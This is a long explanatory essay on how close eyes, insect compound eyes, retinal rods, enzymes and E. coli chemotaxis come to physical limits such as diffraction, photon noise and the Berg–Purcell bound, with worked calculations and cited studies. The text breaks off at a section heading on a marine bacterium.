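# How close biological designs come to physical limits, and what that suggests about the brain's learning

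## What it means for a biological design to be near a limit

Organisms see, swim, fly and digest with parts that natural selection has shaped over billions of years. For many of these jobs, physicists can calculate the best performance any device could reach, and engineers have built machines that do something similar. We can therefore work out how much better an eye or an enzyme could have been. Some organs and molecules perform within a factor of two of the physical limit, while others fall short by a factor of a hundred or more.

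This spread matters for the brain because, if evolution usually gets close to the best possible design, the brain's way of learning is probably close to the best too. If evolution often stops far short, there may be much better ways to learn. People look for evidence in lenses, enzymes and wings because limits such as the maximum sharpness of a lens are much easier to calculate than the best possible way of learning.

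Even experts' lists of near-perfect designs change, so the evidence needs some care. In *Ambitions for theory in the physics of life* (2024), the Princeton physicist William Bialek gave three examples: human vision on a dark night, which can register single photons (the smallest units of light); insect eyes in daylight; and bacteria that follow chemical gradients so reliably that they must be counting every molecule that reaches their surface. The bacterial example has not held up. In *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (2024), Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues measured the signalling inside single cells of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* and found that it captures about a hundredth of the information the arriving molecules carry.

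### Two yardsticks

We can compare a biological design with a physical limit or with an engineered benchmark. The physical limit is the best performance that the laws of physics allow for a stated task under stated conditions, such as size, temperature and time. The gap between the design's present performance and this limit is its headroom. The engineered benchmark is the best performance that human-made devices reach on the same measure.

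Whether a machine outperforms an animal does not show how close the animal's design is to a physical limit. Machines outperform some designs that are near a limit but not others, and the same is true of designs far from a limit.

| | Ahead of machines | Behind machines |
|---|---|---|
| Near the limit | ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the cell's fuel, wastes very little energy, and chemists have built no molecular machine to rival it. | The human eye in daylight comes within about a factor of two of the sharpness that its pupil allows, and a telescope sees far finer detail. |
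| Far from the limit | *E. coli* loses about 99 per cent of the information available to it, and no machine of its size steers itself through a chemical gradient as well. | A field of crops stores about 1 per cent of the sunlight that falls on it, and ordinary solar panels convert more than 20 per cent. |

The table places the eye near the limit, which seems to contradict the fact that a telescope can outperform it.

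### Limits that hold part of the design fixed

The eye and the telescope face different limits because their openings differ in width. Light that passes through an opening of width D spreads out, or diffracts, by an angle of roughly λ/D, where λ is its wavelength. No lens of that width can separate details much finer than this angle. For green light and a pupil 3 millimetres wide, diffraction allows about 95 pairs of light and dark stripes in each degree of the visual field. Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2024), in *Resolution limit of the eye*, used a sliding screen to find the point at which extra resolution stops being visible, and got 94 pixels per degree for black-and-white patterns at the centre of gaze. A stripe pair takes two pixels, so that is 47 pairs, about half of what diffraction allows. The Extremely Large Telescope, under construction in Chile, will have a main mirror 39.3 metres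 across, according to Skai.gr's *ELT* (2026). That is about 13,000 times the width of the pupil, so once astronomers correct for atmospheric blur, the telescope can separate details about 13,000 times finer than diffraction allows for the pupil.

So the eye is close to a constrained limit, meaning the best performance possible with some features of the design, such as its architecture or materials, held fixed. Here the fixed feature is the pupil. A physical limit has conditions too, but they describe the job, whereas a constrained limit also takes part of the solution as given. The distinction is not always clear. An animal that has to carry its eyes around could never use a 39-metre mirror, so it is reasonable to ignore the telescope when judging how well evolution did with a human head, but not when asking how much better seeing can get.

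Insects show how much a fixed architecture can cost even when size stays the same. A compound eye is a dome of many small lenses, each of which contributes roughly one pixel. Bialek (2026), in *Optimization principles, revisited*, goes through the classic calculation. On a head of radius R, lenses of width d give pixels of angular size d/R, which favours small lenses. Diffraction blurs each pixel by λ/d, which favours large ones. The best compromise makes the two equal:

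d/R ≈ λ/d, and so d ≈ √(λR).

For a head 1 millimetre in radius and light with a wavelength of half a micrometre, this gives lenses about 22 micrometres wide and pixels of about 1.3 degrees. No compound eye of that size can do much better. But a single lens 1 millimetre wide would fit on the same head, and diffraction would limit it to about 0.03 degrees, which is about 45 times finer. So a compound eye can be as good as its design permits and still have resolution more than ten times coarser than physics allows for a head of that size.

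The limit on one part of an animal can also depend on the limits of another part. The blowfly has a nerve cell, H1, that responds to movement across a wide field of view. Bialek reports that H1's signals indicate motion with a precision within a factor of two of the best possible using the fly's own lenses and light receptors. Physicists have since built a camera that copies the fly's optical blur and colour sensitivity but collects orders of magnitude more light because it is bigger than a fly. H1 therefore wastes little of the information it receives, but the fly's small size restricts how much it receives. Calling fly vision "near optimal" does not specify which limit is meant.

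### The choice of measure

Bialek insists that anyone who calls a system the best possible must specify which alternatives count as possible and what "best" means. A constrained limit is set by restricting the alternatives. Changing the meaning of "best" can change the verdict just as much.

Two hypothetical pumps each raise water by one metre. The first moves 1 litre a second, uses 12 joules per litre, weighs 50 kilograms and costs £20 to make. The second moves 100 litres a second, uses 20 joules per litre, weighs 100 kilograms and costs £20,000.

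| Measure | Invented pump | Rival | Invented pump is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litres per joule | 0.083 | 0.05 | 1.7 times better |
| Litres per second, per kilogram of pump | 0.02 | 1 | 50 times worse |
| Litres per second | 1 | 100 | 100 times worse |
| Litres per second, per pound of manufacturing cost | 0.05 | 0.005 | 10 times better |

Which pump is better depends on what the pump is for. Only some measures of performance have a physical limit. Lifting a litre of water by a metre takes at least 9.8 joules, so the invented pump could cut its energy use by only about a fifth. The number of litres pumped per second has no upper limit until the pump's size is fixed, and physics sets no limit on the price in pounds.

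Real comparisons have the same problem. AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019) is a plan to compare the two kinds of design on both absolute performance and performance per unit of energy or mass. For the Wright brothers' first aeroplane, AI Impacts calculated scores of 0.08 to 0.17 metres flown per kilojoule and 0.02 to 0.06 kilogram-metres (mass times distance) per joule. Distance per unit of energy favours light fliers. A butterfly gets further on a kilojoule than an airliner, however good or bad its wings are, and including the mass moved removes most of that advantage.

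*E. coli* is harder to judge, because it makes sense to measure either the information it obtains or how fast it climbs a chemical gradient. It falls short of the physical limit on information by a factor of about a hundred. But Endres (2026) points out in *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* that when Mattingly's group simulated an ideal cell that used every arriving molecule, it climbed the gradient only a few times faster. If finding food is what counts, *E. coli* has much less room to improve than the lost information suggests.

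Comparing a design with a physical limit can also leave out the energy it uses. An eye can be near the limit for sensitivity but far from the best use of an animal's energy. The receptor cells that detect single photons are among the cells that use the most energy in the body, and Bialek concedes that nobody knows how to weigh that energy use against the benefit of seeing in the dark.

A good score also means less when almost any design would get it. Bialek describes a calculation of how much information an array of light receptors captures from natural scenes. A perfectly regular grid captured the most, but over a wide range of conditions randomly scattered receptors captured only a few per cent less. The human retina therefore loses almost no information by being irregular, and its near-optimal score is not evidence that selection adjusted each cell's position.

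### Why gaps are counted in factors of ten

These gaps range from a factor of two to a factor of thousands or millions, so people usually measure them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The H1 cell's shortfall is at most 0.3 orders of magnitude, the bacterium's information loss is about two, and the telescope's advantage over the pupil is about four. A finer scale would add little, since many of the estimates are only accurate to within a factor of two or three. Losses at successive stages are also easy to combine because their orders of magnitude add, so a tenfold loss followed by a hundredfold loss is a loss of three orders of magnitude.

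When efficiencies are compared in orders of magnitude, the size of an improvement depends on whether we measure useful work or waste heat. A motor that goes from 90 to 99 per cent efficiency does only 0.04 of an order of magnitude more work with the same fuel, but its waste heat falls by a full order of magnitude. The improvement therefore matters much more if the motor was limited by overheating than if it was limited by fuel.

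### Heat, noise and information

Several limits on small biological systems come from the random motion of molecules. The typical energy of this motion is kT, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. *Rule of thumb for KbT*, an entry in the BioNumbers database of biological measurements, gives kT as about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. The chance that thermal motion supplies an energy E in a particular place falls as e^(−E/kT), from more than one in three at 1 kT to about one in 500 million at 20 kT. A change that takes only about 1 kT will therefore keep happening by accident, and a step that a cell relies on must involve much more energy. The Neher Lab (2018), a biophysics group in Basel, estimates that a photon of visible light carries about 80 kT, which helps explain how a single photon can trigger a receptor that heat rarely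 sets off.

Cells power much of their work by splitting the molecule ATP (adenosine triphosphate). The energy this releases depends on the concentrations of ATP and its breakdown products. Textbooks often give the value for standard laboratory conditions, about 30 kilojoules per mole, or 12 kT per molecule. Living cells keep ATP plentiful compared with its products, which raises the value to 40 to 60 kilojoules per mole, or roughly 20 kT per molecule, according to BioNumbers. This difference can undermine a claim of optimality. Lecture notes from the Neher Lab give ATP synthase an efficiency of nearly 100 per cent, on the basis that three protons each release about 4 kT as they cross a membrane and making an ATP takes 12 kT. If making an ATP takes 20 kT, three such protons cannot supply enough energy, so the enzyme must be using more protons or a higher voltage. The enzyme may still be very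 efficient, but the calculation in the notes does not show that it is.

Noise is the random part of a measurement, and signal is the part that depends on the thing measured. Photons and molecules arrive at random, so if a receptor catches N of them on average, its count varies by about √N. In the fly experiments that Bialek describes, each receptor caught about 10,000 photons a second, or 100 in a hundredth of a second. The count therefore varied by about 10, or 10 per cent. The contrasts in the picture were roughly the same size, so signal and noise were about equal. Averaging over a thousand receptors cuts the noise by a factor of about 30. Halving the error takes four times as many photons, which have to come from a larger detector, a longer wait or a brighter scene. A limit on sensing therefore means little without a stated detector size and measurement time.

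The bit puts signal and noise on a common scale. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. For a signal and noise that both follow the familiar bell curve, a single measurement yields

½ log₂(1 + S) bits,

where S is the variance of the signal divided by the variance of the noise. The fly's receptor, with S near 1, gets half a bit from each hundredth of a second. With a hundred times as much light it would get about 3.3 bits, less than seven times as many.

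Processing information also has a minimum energy requirement, but only when a bit is erased. Erasing a bit means putting a memory that could be in either of two states into a single state, regardless of which it held before. This reduces the memory's disorder, so the disorder of its surroundings must increase by at least as much, which requires releasing at least kT ln 2 of heat into them. This is the Landauer limit, which the physicist Rolf Landauer proposed in 1961. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, it is about 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The energy from one ATP molecule in a cell would be enough to erase nearly thirty bits at this limit.

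*Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues, 2025) stresses that the Landauer limit applies only to operations that erase information, so a computer that never erased anything could in principle go below it. A device reaches the limit only by erasing infinitely slowly, and any real erasure uses more energy, so nobody expects working hardware to reach it. The paper puts modern computers a billion times, or nine orders of magnitude, above the limit. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) allows ten erasures for each arithmetic operation on an AI chip and estimates a gap of about six and a half orders of magnitude. Much of the difference between the two estimates probably comes from the choice of machine and of what counts as one operation.

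## How close eyes come to the limits of light

An eye has to catch light and separate it by direction. A perfect eye would register every photon that reached it, give no signal in the dark, and blur the image no more than diffraction requires. Measurements by Ashraf and colleagues showed that the human eye comes within a factor of two of the diffraction limit in daylight. At night it loses most of the photons that arrive, and its reputation for perfection comes from how it responds to the few that get through.

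### From the cornea to an electrical signal

The cornea, the clear front of the eye, reflects about 4 per cent of the light that reaches it. The lens and fluids behind it absorb roughly half of the rest, so about 48 photons in every 100 reach the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back. The receptors for dim light are rods, thin cells that light passes through lengthwise. Rieke and Baylor (1998), in *Single-photon detection by rod cells of the retina*, put the chance that a human rod absorbs a blue-green photon travelling along it at 50 per cent, and the chance that an absorbed photon sets off an electrical response at two-thirds. These figures give about 16 responses for every 100 photons at the cornea, and the true number must be lower because some photons miss the rods. Holmes, Victora and colleagues (2018), in *Testing the limits of human vision with quantum states of light*, estimate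 that the eye loses 90 to 97 per cent of the light, which leaves 3 to 10 photons in every 100. A perfect detector in place of the eye would therefore catch between 6 and 30 times as many photons.

A rod absorbs light with rhodopsin, a protein wrapped around a small molecule that changes shape when it absorbs a photon. This change turns the protein into a catalyst. As rhodopsin drifts around its membrane, it collides with copies of another protein, transducin, and switches on at least 1,000 of them within a second, which is close to the fastest rate at which diffusing molecules can meet. Each transducin switches on one enzyme, and each enzyme destroys at least 50 molecules of a chemical messenger called cyclic GMP. In the dark, this messenger keeps channels in the rod's surface open, and a steady current of ions (charged atoms) flows in through them. When the messenger's level falls, several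 hundred channels close. According to Rieke and Baylor, a single photon keeps at least a million ions out of the cell.

Baylor, Lamb and Yau (1979), in *Responses of retinal rods to single photons*, measured this change directly. They sucked the light-sensitive end of a toad rod into a tight glass tube and recorded its current while giving it dim flashes of constant strength. The flashes tended either to do nothing or to cut the current by about 1 picoampere (a trillionth of an ampere), which was 5 per cent of the current in the dark. With brighter flashes, the share that produced a response rose as it should if each response came from one photon. The rod's sensitivity varied by a factor of 100,000 across the wavelengths they tried, but when a red photon did produce a response, it was the same size as the response to a blue one.

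The responses were also surprisingly uniform, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 picoamperes. Without this uniformity, the response to one photon would often resemble the response to two. Each response starts with one molecule, and if that molecule switched off at a random moment, as a radioactive atom decays, the standard deviation would be as large as the average. Pugh (2018), in *The discovery of the ability of rod photoreceptors to signal single photons*, attributes the uniformity partly to rhodopsin shutting down in several steps, so that the random delays average out, and partly to a feedback reaction that damps unusually long responses.

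### The dimmest visible flash

In 1942, Selig Hecht, Simon Shlaer and Maurice Pirenne worked out that rods respond to single photons, without recording from any cells. They sat in the dark, looked at very faint blue-green flashes and said after each one whether they had seen it. To be seen 60 per cent of the time, a flash had to deliver between 54 and 148 photons to the cornea, depending on the observer. Nobody knew exactly how many of those photons the rods absorbed, so the experimenters found a method that didn't require that number.

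Bialek's lecture notes, *Photon counting in vision*, set out the reasoning. Photons arrive at random, so flashes of the same nominal brightness deliver different numbers of them. Suppose that an observer sees a flash whenever the rods absorb at least K photons. If they absorb M on average, the chance of seeing it is

P(see) = Σ e^(−M) Mⁿ / n!, summed over every n from K upwards.

M is the brightness of the flash multiplied by the unknown fraction of photons that the rods absorb. On a logarithmic brightness scale, changing that fraction shifts the curve sideways without changing its shape, while changing K changes its steepness. If one photon were enough (K = 1), going from seeing 10 per cent of flashes to 90 per cent would take a 22-fold increase in brightness. If six were needed (K = 6), it would take a threefold increase. The measured curves were steep and fitted a K of 5 to 7.

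The flash covered about 500 rods. Six photons scattered over that many rods will put two in the same rod only about 3 per cent of the time, so single rods must have been responding to single photons. This conclusion has held up very well, but the figure of 5 to 7 photons has not, because it depends on how sure people want to be before they say they saw a flash. Van der Velden's similar experiment in the Netherlands tolerated more false alarms and found a threshold of two. In 1972, Barbara Sakitt asked observers to rate every flash from 0 to 6, and their ratings fitted a visual system that counts photons from one or two upwards.

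### False photons

People have good reason to be cautious, because heat can also change the shape of rhodopsin. The rod responds to this exactly as it does to a photon, so no later stage of the visual system can tell the two apart with certainty. These false signals set the noise floor of night vision, the level below which real signals can't be reliably distinguished from false ones.

Rieke and Baylor put the rate in mammals at one false signal per rod every 90 seconds. *Processing of single-photon responses in the mammalian On and Off retinal pathways* (Takeshita, Smeds and Ala-Laurila, 2017) uses lower rates, equivalent to one every 200 to 330 seconds. A rod contains about 100 million rhodopsin molecules, so each molecule produces a false signal roughly once every 300 to 1,000 years. Much of this stability comes from the protein. According to Pugh's comparison, heat triggers the same change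 about 1,000 times as often in rhodopsin's light-sensitive part when that part is in detergent. At that rate, each rod would produce at least six false signals a second and nobody could see at night.

Even with such a stable molecule, the eye's roughly 100 million rods produce between 300,000 and a million false signals every second. A patch of 500 rods will produce about one in the 0.3 seconds that a rod's response lasts. An observer who said yes to any single signal would then raise a false alarm on 63 per cent of the trials with no flash. Requiring two signals would reduce this to 26 per cent, and requiring six would reduce it to less than 0.1 per cent. The high threshold that Hecht's group found is about what we would expect from people trying to avoid false alarms.

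It is less clear whether this noise sets the limit on human vision. Rieke and Baylor argue that it does, because the rate of false events that best explains people's mistakes is within a factor of two of the rate in single rods. That would mean the rest of the visual system adds almost no noise. Takeshita and colleagues are more doubtful. They describe a pathway through the retina that passes a signal only when two or more photons arrive almost together. This pathway cuts false alarms more than 30-fold but discards up to 90 per cent of single-photon signals, and its remaining noise seems to arise after the rods. A second pathway keeps both the single-photon signals and the noise, and nobody knows which pathway people rely on in the dark.

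Thermal noise is a constrained limit because it applies to a particular pigment at a particular temperature. Toad rods at 20°C contain far more rhodopsin than ours, but each molecule activates spontaneously only once every few thousand years, about a tenth as often as in a mammal at 37°C. Some of the false signals in our rods are probably due to our being warm-blooded.

### Whether people can see one photon

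A rod can respond to a single photon, but this does not guarantee that a person can see one. Ordinary lamps and lasers cannot test this, because a flash that averages one photon sometimes contains two or three. In *Direct detection of a single photon by humans* (2016), Tinsley, Molodtsov and colleagues used a crystal that occasionally turns one ultraviolet photon into a pair of visible ones. When a camera detected one photon of the pair, they knew the other was heading for the participant's eye.

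Each trial had two intervals of a thousandth of a second, 0.8 seconds apart and marked by sounds, and the photon could arrive in only one of them. The participant chose an interval and rated his confidence on a three-point scale. Three men in their twenties each did up to 20 sessions of about two hours, for a total of 30,767 trials. In 2,420 of those, the camera detected exactly one partner photon. The men were right on 51.6 per cent of these (standard error 1.0, P = 0.0545), where guessing would give 50 per cent. On the 242 trials they rated most confident, they were right 60 per cent of the time (standard error 3, P = 0.001). None of the three had a significant result individually, so the experimenters pooled their answers.

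Even excellent eyesight should produce only a tiny effect. The second photon reached the cornea in only about 20 per cent of the selected trials, and Tinsley and colleagues assumed that the eye registers about 30 per cent of the photons that reach it. The eye would therefore register the photon in about 6 per cent of these trials, and an ideal observer who guessed on the rest would score about 53 per cent.

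The assumed 30 per cent, though, is well above the 3 to 10 per cent that Holmes and colleagues allow. With their figures, the best possible score falls to between 50.3 and 51 per cent, which is below what the three men achieved. The high-confidence result is even harder to explain. Getting 60 per cent right on 242 trials means detecting a photon in about 48 of them and guessing the rest, but at those rates a photon would have triggered a rod in only about 15 to 48 trials in the whole experiment. Even at the top of that range, the men would have had to notice every one and feel sure about it. The margins of error are too wide for this to be a refutation, but either the eye catches more photons than Holmes and colleagues think or luck improved the result.

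Holmes and colleagues consider it likely that people can see single photons, but they want a much larger experiment with as many blank trials as real ones. Takeshita and colleagues report that in an earlier test with a single-photon source, which Holmes and others presented in 2015, people detected hardly any of the photons. Since then physicists have mostly prepared for better experiments. *Quantum detector tomography applied to the human visual system* (2022) proposes a new test and simulates it on a computer. *Direct measurement of darkness using a standard single-photon avalanche photodiode* (2024) points out that studies of this kind typically don't report how dark the room was, and says only that people might perceive single photons. *Introduction to Quantum Ophthalmology* (2026), a review, still relies on the 2016 experiment for the claim that people can see them. The evidence for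 that claim comes mainly from three men, although the evidence that rods detect single photons is overwhelming.

### Diffraction and the spacing of cones

In daylight the eye has more than enough light, and sharpness matters more than sensitivity. Vision then depends on cones, which are packed most tightly in the fovea, a small pit at the centre of the retina. With green light and a 3-millimetre pupil, diffraction spreads a point of light over about 0.01 degrees, or 3 micrometres on the retina. The cones at the centre of the fovea are about 2.5 micrometres apart, so their spacing is well matched to the blur from diffraction.

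The match is approximate. Seeing a pair of stripes takes at least one cone for the light stripe and one for the dark, so this spacing allows about 58 pairs per degree, compared with the 95 that diffraction allows and the 47 that people can see. Packing the cones more tightly would gain little, because even a perfect lens passes only about 40 per cent of the contrast of stripes twice as wide as the finest it can transmit, and the contrast falls to nothing as the stripes narrow to that limit. Much narrower cones would also leak light into their neighbours, because they would be only a few wavelengths wide.

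The human eye is near the diffraction limit only when bright light has narrowed its pupil. In the dark the pupil opens to about 7 millimetres, which by diffraction alone should allow more than 220 pairs per degree. But the image gets blurrier as the pupil widens, because the outer parts of the cornea and lens focus light in slightly different places. These errors, called aberrations, matter less at night than the size of the gap suggests, since rods pool their signals over large areas and could not resolve the fine detail anyway.

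### The compound eye's handicap

The best width for a facet, one of a compound eye's many small lenses, is about √(λR), where λ is the wavelength of light and R is the radius of the eye. For a bee with R = 3 millimetres and light of 400 nanometres, that is 35 micrometres. Richard Feynman worked this example in his physics lectures and compared it with a measured width of 30 micrometres. Feynman guessed the value of R, so the close agreement is partly luck. Halving R would lower the prediction to 24 micrometres. Horace Barlow's 1952 comparison of 27 species of bees, wasps and their relatives is better evidence. He found that facets widen roughly with the square root of the size of the eye.

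So selection seems to have found the right facet width many times, but for a poor design, the compound eye. At the best width each pixel covers an angle of √(λ/R), so making the image twice as sharp requires an eye with four times the radius. Matching the 94 pixels per degree of human vision, with light of half a micrometre, would take a compound eye with a radius of about 15 metres, or about 7 metres under a looser rule that lets the blur cover two facets. The facets of the 15-metre eye would be 2.7 millimetres wide, nearly as wide as a human pupil, because each facet has to overcome diffraction by itself. A camera eye like ours uses one wide lens for all its pixels.

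These figures are a little unfair because humans see sharply only at the centre of gaze. Kuno Kirschfeld allowed for that in 1976 and estimated that the compound eye would be about a metre across. Compound eyes do have advantages for a small animal, since they are thin and cover a very wide field of view.

### Eyes against engineered detectors

Rieke and Baylor compared a mammal's rod with two light detectors of the 1990s. One was a photomultiplier, a vacuum tube that turns one photon into a burst of electrons. The other was a CCD, the kind of chip then common in digital cameras. The table gives their figures, plus false signals calculated per square millimetre.

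| Detector | Share of arriving photons registered | False signals per second, per pixel | False signals per second, per mm² | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rod | 25% | 0.012 | about 3,400 | 300 milliseconds |
| Photomultiplier | 25% | 5 to 10 | under 0.1 | under 10 nanoseconds |
| CCD | 75% | 1 | about 17,000 | 100 milliseconds |

A rod produces hundreds of times less noise per pixel than a photomultiplier. But the photomultiplier's single pixel is more than 25 million times larger, and for the same area it produces over 30,000 times less noise than the rod. Which is better depends on whether the task is to form an image or just to detect light. An informal estimate that photodetectors are about three orders of magnitude worse than the eye could therefore be right by one measure and badly wrong by another.

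Detectors have improved since then. The camera that Tinsley and colleagues used to catch the partner photons registered 95 per cent of those that reached it. Standard single-photon detectors still produce 10 to 1,000 false counts a second, according to *Direct measurement of darkness using a standard single-photon avalanche photodiode*, but superconducting nanowire detectors produce far fewer. Each is a very thin wire, kept just cold enough to conduct without resistance, in which one photon creates a brief patch of resistance. Dileep Reddy and colleagues reported in 2020 that theirs registered 98 per cent of infrared photons, and the quietest nanowire detectors can run for hours without a false count. They have to be within a few degrees of absolute zero, which takes a refrigerator far larger than the detector. A rod runs at body temperature, is a few micrometres wide and contains its own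 power supply. No engineered detector matches it under those conditions, but a refrigerated one can catch about ten times as many of the photons that reach it as the eye catches of those that reach the cornea.

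## Bacteria following chemical gradients

For almost fifty years, biophysicists believed that bacteria count molecules much as rods count photons, and so follow chemical gradients (a behaviour called chemotaxis) about as accurately as physics allows. In *Predicted Auxiliary Navigation Mechanism of Peritrichously Flagellated Chemotactic Bacteria*, Vladimirov, Lebiedz and Sourjik (2010) expected selection to have strongly optimised chemotaxis, because it gives bacteria a significant competitive advantage and they evolve fast. Measurements by Mattingly's group show that *E. coli* follows gradients less accurately than biophysicists had believed, but researchers disagree about how much the shortfall matters to the cell.

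### Runs and tumbles

*E. coli* is about 1 micrometre wide and swims with several helical filaments called flagella, each with its own rotary motor. When the motors turn counterclockwise, the flagella form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in what is called a run (*Drift velocity of bacterial chemotaxis in dynamic chemical environments*). When one or more motors turn clockwise, their flagella leave the bundle and the cell tumbles, which points it in a new direction. Cells swim at about 23 micrometres a second and keep roughly the same heading for about a second.

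In uniform surroundings this produces a random walk. To move towards an attractant, such as the amino acid aspartate, the cell only has to delay tumbling while the concentration is rising, without ever determining the gradient's direction.

The cell compares concentrations over time because its body is too short to compare front and back usefully. If the concentration rises by 10 per cent per millimetre, it differs by only 0.01 per cent between two points 1 micrometre apart, but changes by 0.23 per cent over a one-second run.

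Receptors on the cell's surface control an enzyme called CheA, which attaches phosphate to a messenger protein, CheY. With phosphate attached, CheY makes the motors more likely to turn clockwise. When more attractant binds to the receptors, CheA becomes less active within a fraction of a second, and the cell tumbles less often. Over the next seven to ten seconds, CheA returns to its usual activity, even if the concentration stays high. This adaptation makes the cell respond to recent changes in concentration rather than to its steady level.

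### The Berg–Purcell limit

Molecules reach the receptors at random, which limits how accurately any small sensor can measure a concentration. Berg and Purcell worked out this limit in *Physics of Chemoreception* (1977), and Bialek and Setayeshgar give a short version of the argument in *Physical limits to biochemical signaling*.

Imagine a sensor that counts the molecules inside a cube of width a. If the average concentration is c, the cube holds about ca³ molecules, and the count varies by the square root of that number. The fractional error of one count is therefore 1/√(ca³). Counting again immediately would not help, because most of the same molecules would still be there. Molecules with diffusion coefficient D take about a²/D to leave the cube and let others replace them, so in a time T the sensor gets about DT/a² independent counts. Averaging these divides the error by the square root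 of their number:

δc/c ≈ 1/√(ca³ × DT/a²) = 1/√(DacT).

At a concentration of 1 micromolar, a cube 1 micrometre wide holds about 600 molecules of aspartate. The count varies by about 25, or 4 per cent. Aspartate has a diffusion coefficient of about 800 square micrometres per second, so new molecules replace the old ones in about a thousandth of a second. A sensor the size of the cube therefore gets about 800 independent counts in one second, which reduces the error to about 0.14 per cent. A more rigorous calculation by Bialek and Setayeshgar, which includes the binding of molecules to receptors, gives an error smaller by a factor of √π, or 0.08 per cent.

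The limit depends on the sensor's width, not its area, because receptors close together tend to encounter the same molecules. A single receptor 1 nanometre wide could measure the concentration to within about 5 per cent in a second. Roughly a thousand of them scattered over a cell 1 micrometre wide would measure it about as accurately as a complete covering. Berg and Purcell concluded that a cell needs receptors on only a small part of its surface, which leaves room for receptors of other kinds.

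### The argument of 1977

Berg and Purcell also argued that real bacteria come close to the limit. They assumed that, during a single run, a cell has to measure the change in concentration with an error smaller than the change itself. Even a perfect counter would need a minimum time to do this, and measured runs were only slightly longer. They concluded that the cell's machinery must be nearly optimal. The margin is similarly narrow in the worked example, where the concentration changes by 0.23 per cent during the run and a perfect counter's error is about 0.14 per cent.

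Showing that a cell could make a measurement does not show that it does. Berg and Purcell could not measure how accurately a cell sensed the concentration. They inferred its accuracy by observing that bacteria climb gradients and assuming that climbing requires a reliable measurement on every run.

Mattingly and colleagues reject that assumption. A cell's progress is the sum of many runs, so it will drift up the gradient even if its uphill runs are, on average, only slightly longer than its downhill ones. Berg and Purcell's condition requires a signal-to-noise ratio of at least about 5.3 for the arriving molecules. In simulations by Mattingly's group, cells still climbed the gradient when the ratio was only 0.15.

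### Very little information, used well

In *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited* (2021), Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues derived a maximum speed for a cell climbing a chemical gradient. This maximum rises as the square root of the information the cell gets per second. They then measured climbing speed and information rate in *E. coli*.

The cells got roughly 0.01 bits per second in gradients that were millimetres to a centimetre long. The rate grows with the square of the gradient's steepness. Based on the group's measurements, it is about 0.002 bits per second where the concentration rises by 10 per cent per millimetre and 0.035 where it rises by 40 per cent. A run lasts about a second, so in that time the cell gets about a hundredth of the one bit it takes to tell uphill from downhill. With that much information, a guess between the two would be right at most 56 per cent of the time,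 so the cell decides when to tumble on very weak evidence.

However, *E. coli* uses this evidence well. The group filmed cells in gradients of four steepnesses, collecting more than 100,000 seconds of swimming tracks for each. In the shallowest, the cells drifted uphill at about 0.4 micrometres a second, or 2 per cent of their swimming speed. Across all the gradients, they drifted uphill at 66 per cent (± 5) of the highest speed possible with the information that CheA's activity carried. *E. coli* is therefore close to a constrained limit, one that treats the information reaching CheA as fixed. The result doesn't explain why the cell doesn't get more information.

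### What an ideal cell could know

To answer that, the group had to work out how much a perfect counter could learn from the arriving molecules. The useful quantity is the rate at which the concentration is changing, since that determines whether the cell should keep going. A simple argument from Endres (2026), in *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits*, shows roughly how the calculation goes. A cell that swims at speed v for a time τ, up a gradient of steepness g, sees the concentration change by a fraction gvτ. If r molecules arrive per second, it counts rτ of them, with a fractional error of about 1/√(rτ). The signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the squares of these two quantities, is therefore

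(gvτ)² × rτ = g²v²rτ³.

The time appears cubed because a longer run makes the change bigger and also gives the cell more molecules to count.

Mattingly and colleagues derived a formula of the same form more rigorously. They treated the signal as a random quantity that fades over about 1.2 seconds as the cell changes direction, and found the best running estimate of it from all past arrivals. When the signal-to-noise ratio is small, the information per second is proportional to that ratio. At 1 micromolar, in a shallow gradient that rises by 5 per cent per millimetre, the formula gives about 0.045 bits per second, so even a perfect counter couldn't tell uphill from downhill on most runs.

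The group's physical limit still depends partly on *E. coli*'s design. It assumes the cell's swimming speed and run length, and it includes only the molecules that reach a disc 60 nanometres in radius, the size of the patch where the cell gathers its receptors. At 1 micromolar, about 120,000 molecules reach that disc each second. A sphere 1 micrometre across that absorbed molecules over its whole surface would catch about 26 times as many, so the best possible cell of this size could do better than the group's ideal one.

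### Measuring what the cell knows

The group then measured how much of this information survives inside the cell. They tracked CheA's activity using Förster resonance energy transfer (FRET). They attached a red fluorescent protein to CheY and a yellow one to CheZ, a protein that removes CheY's phosphate. When CheA is more active, more CheY and CheZ molecules pair up, bringing the yellow protein close enough to pass energy to the red one. The resulting change in the colours the cell gives off shows how active CheA is.

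The researchers stuck cells to a glass surface by their flagella and pumped aspartate solutions past them, switching between concentrations in about a tenth of a second. They measured how strongly CheA responded and how quickly it adapted, using ten small steps up in concentration and ten down. They then recorded for about twenty minutes at a constant concentration to measure how much CheA's activity fluctuated. They repeated this at 0.1, 1 and 10 micromolar, and separately tracked free-swimming cells to learn what signals they would encounter. From these measurements they calculated how well CheA's activity could reveal the rate of change in concentration.

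CheA's activity drifted up and down over about ten seconds, and these fluctuations were much larger than the random arrival of molecules could explain. In very shallow gradients, CheA carried at most 1.4 per cent (± 0.2) of the available information, reaching this peak at a concentration near 1 micromolar. Information is proportional to the number of molecules in this range, so the cell did about as well as a perfect counter that registered only 1,700 of the 120,000 molecules arriving each second. The share was smaller at lower concentrations and at higher ones, where more molecules arrived but the cell responded less to each.

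In a gradient that rose by 40 per cent per millimetre, the share reached about 10 per cent. The cell's receptors were no better there, but the signal was strong enough for even a poor sensor to follow it fairly well, so a perfect counter had less room to improve on it. The final paper, *E. coli chemosensing accuracy is not limited by stochastic molecule arrivals*, appeared in *Nature Physics* in January 2026.

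These figures describe a typical cell and combine measurements from different cells, because the group could not measure swimming, response and noise in the same one. The group estimates that a cell better than 95 per cent of the population might be five times closer to the limit. The method also couldn't detect very fast fluctuations in CheA, so the group assumed that arriving molecules cause all the noise at those speeds. Any additional noise would make the true share smaller.

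### The revised estimate for a marine bacterium

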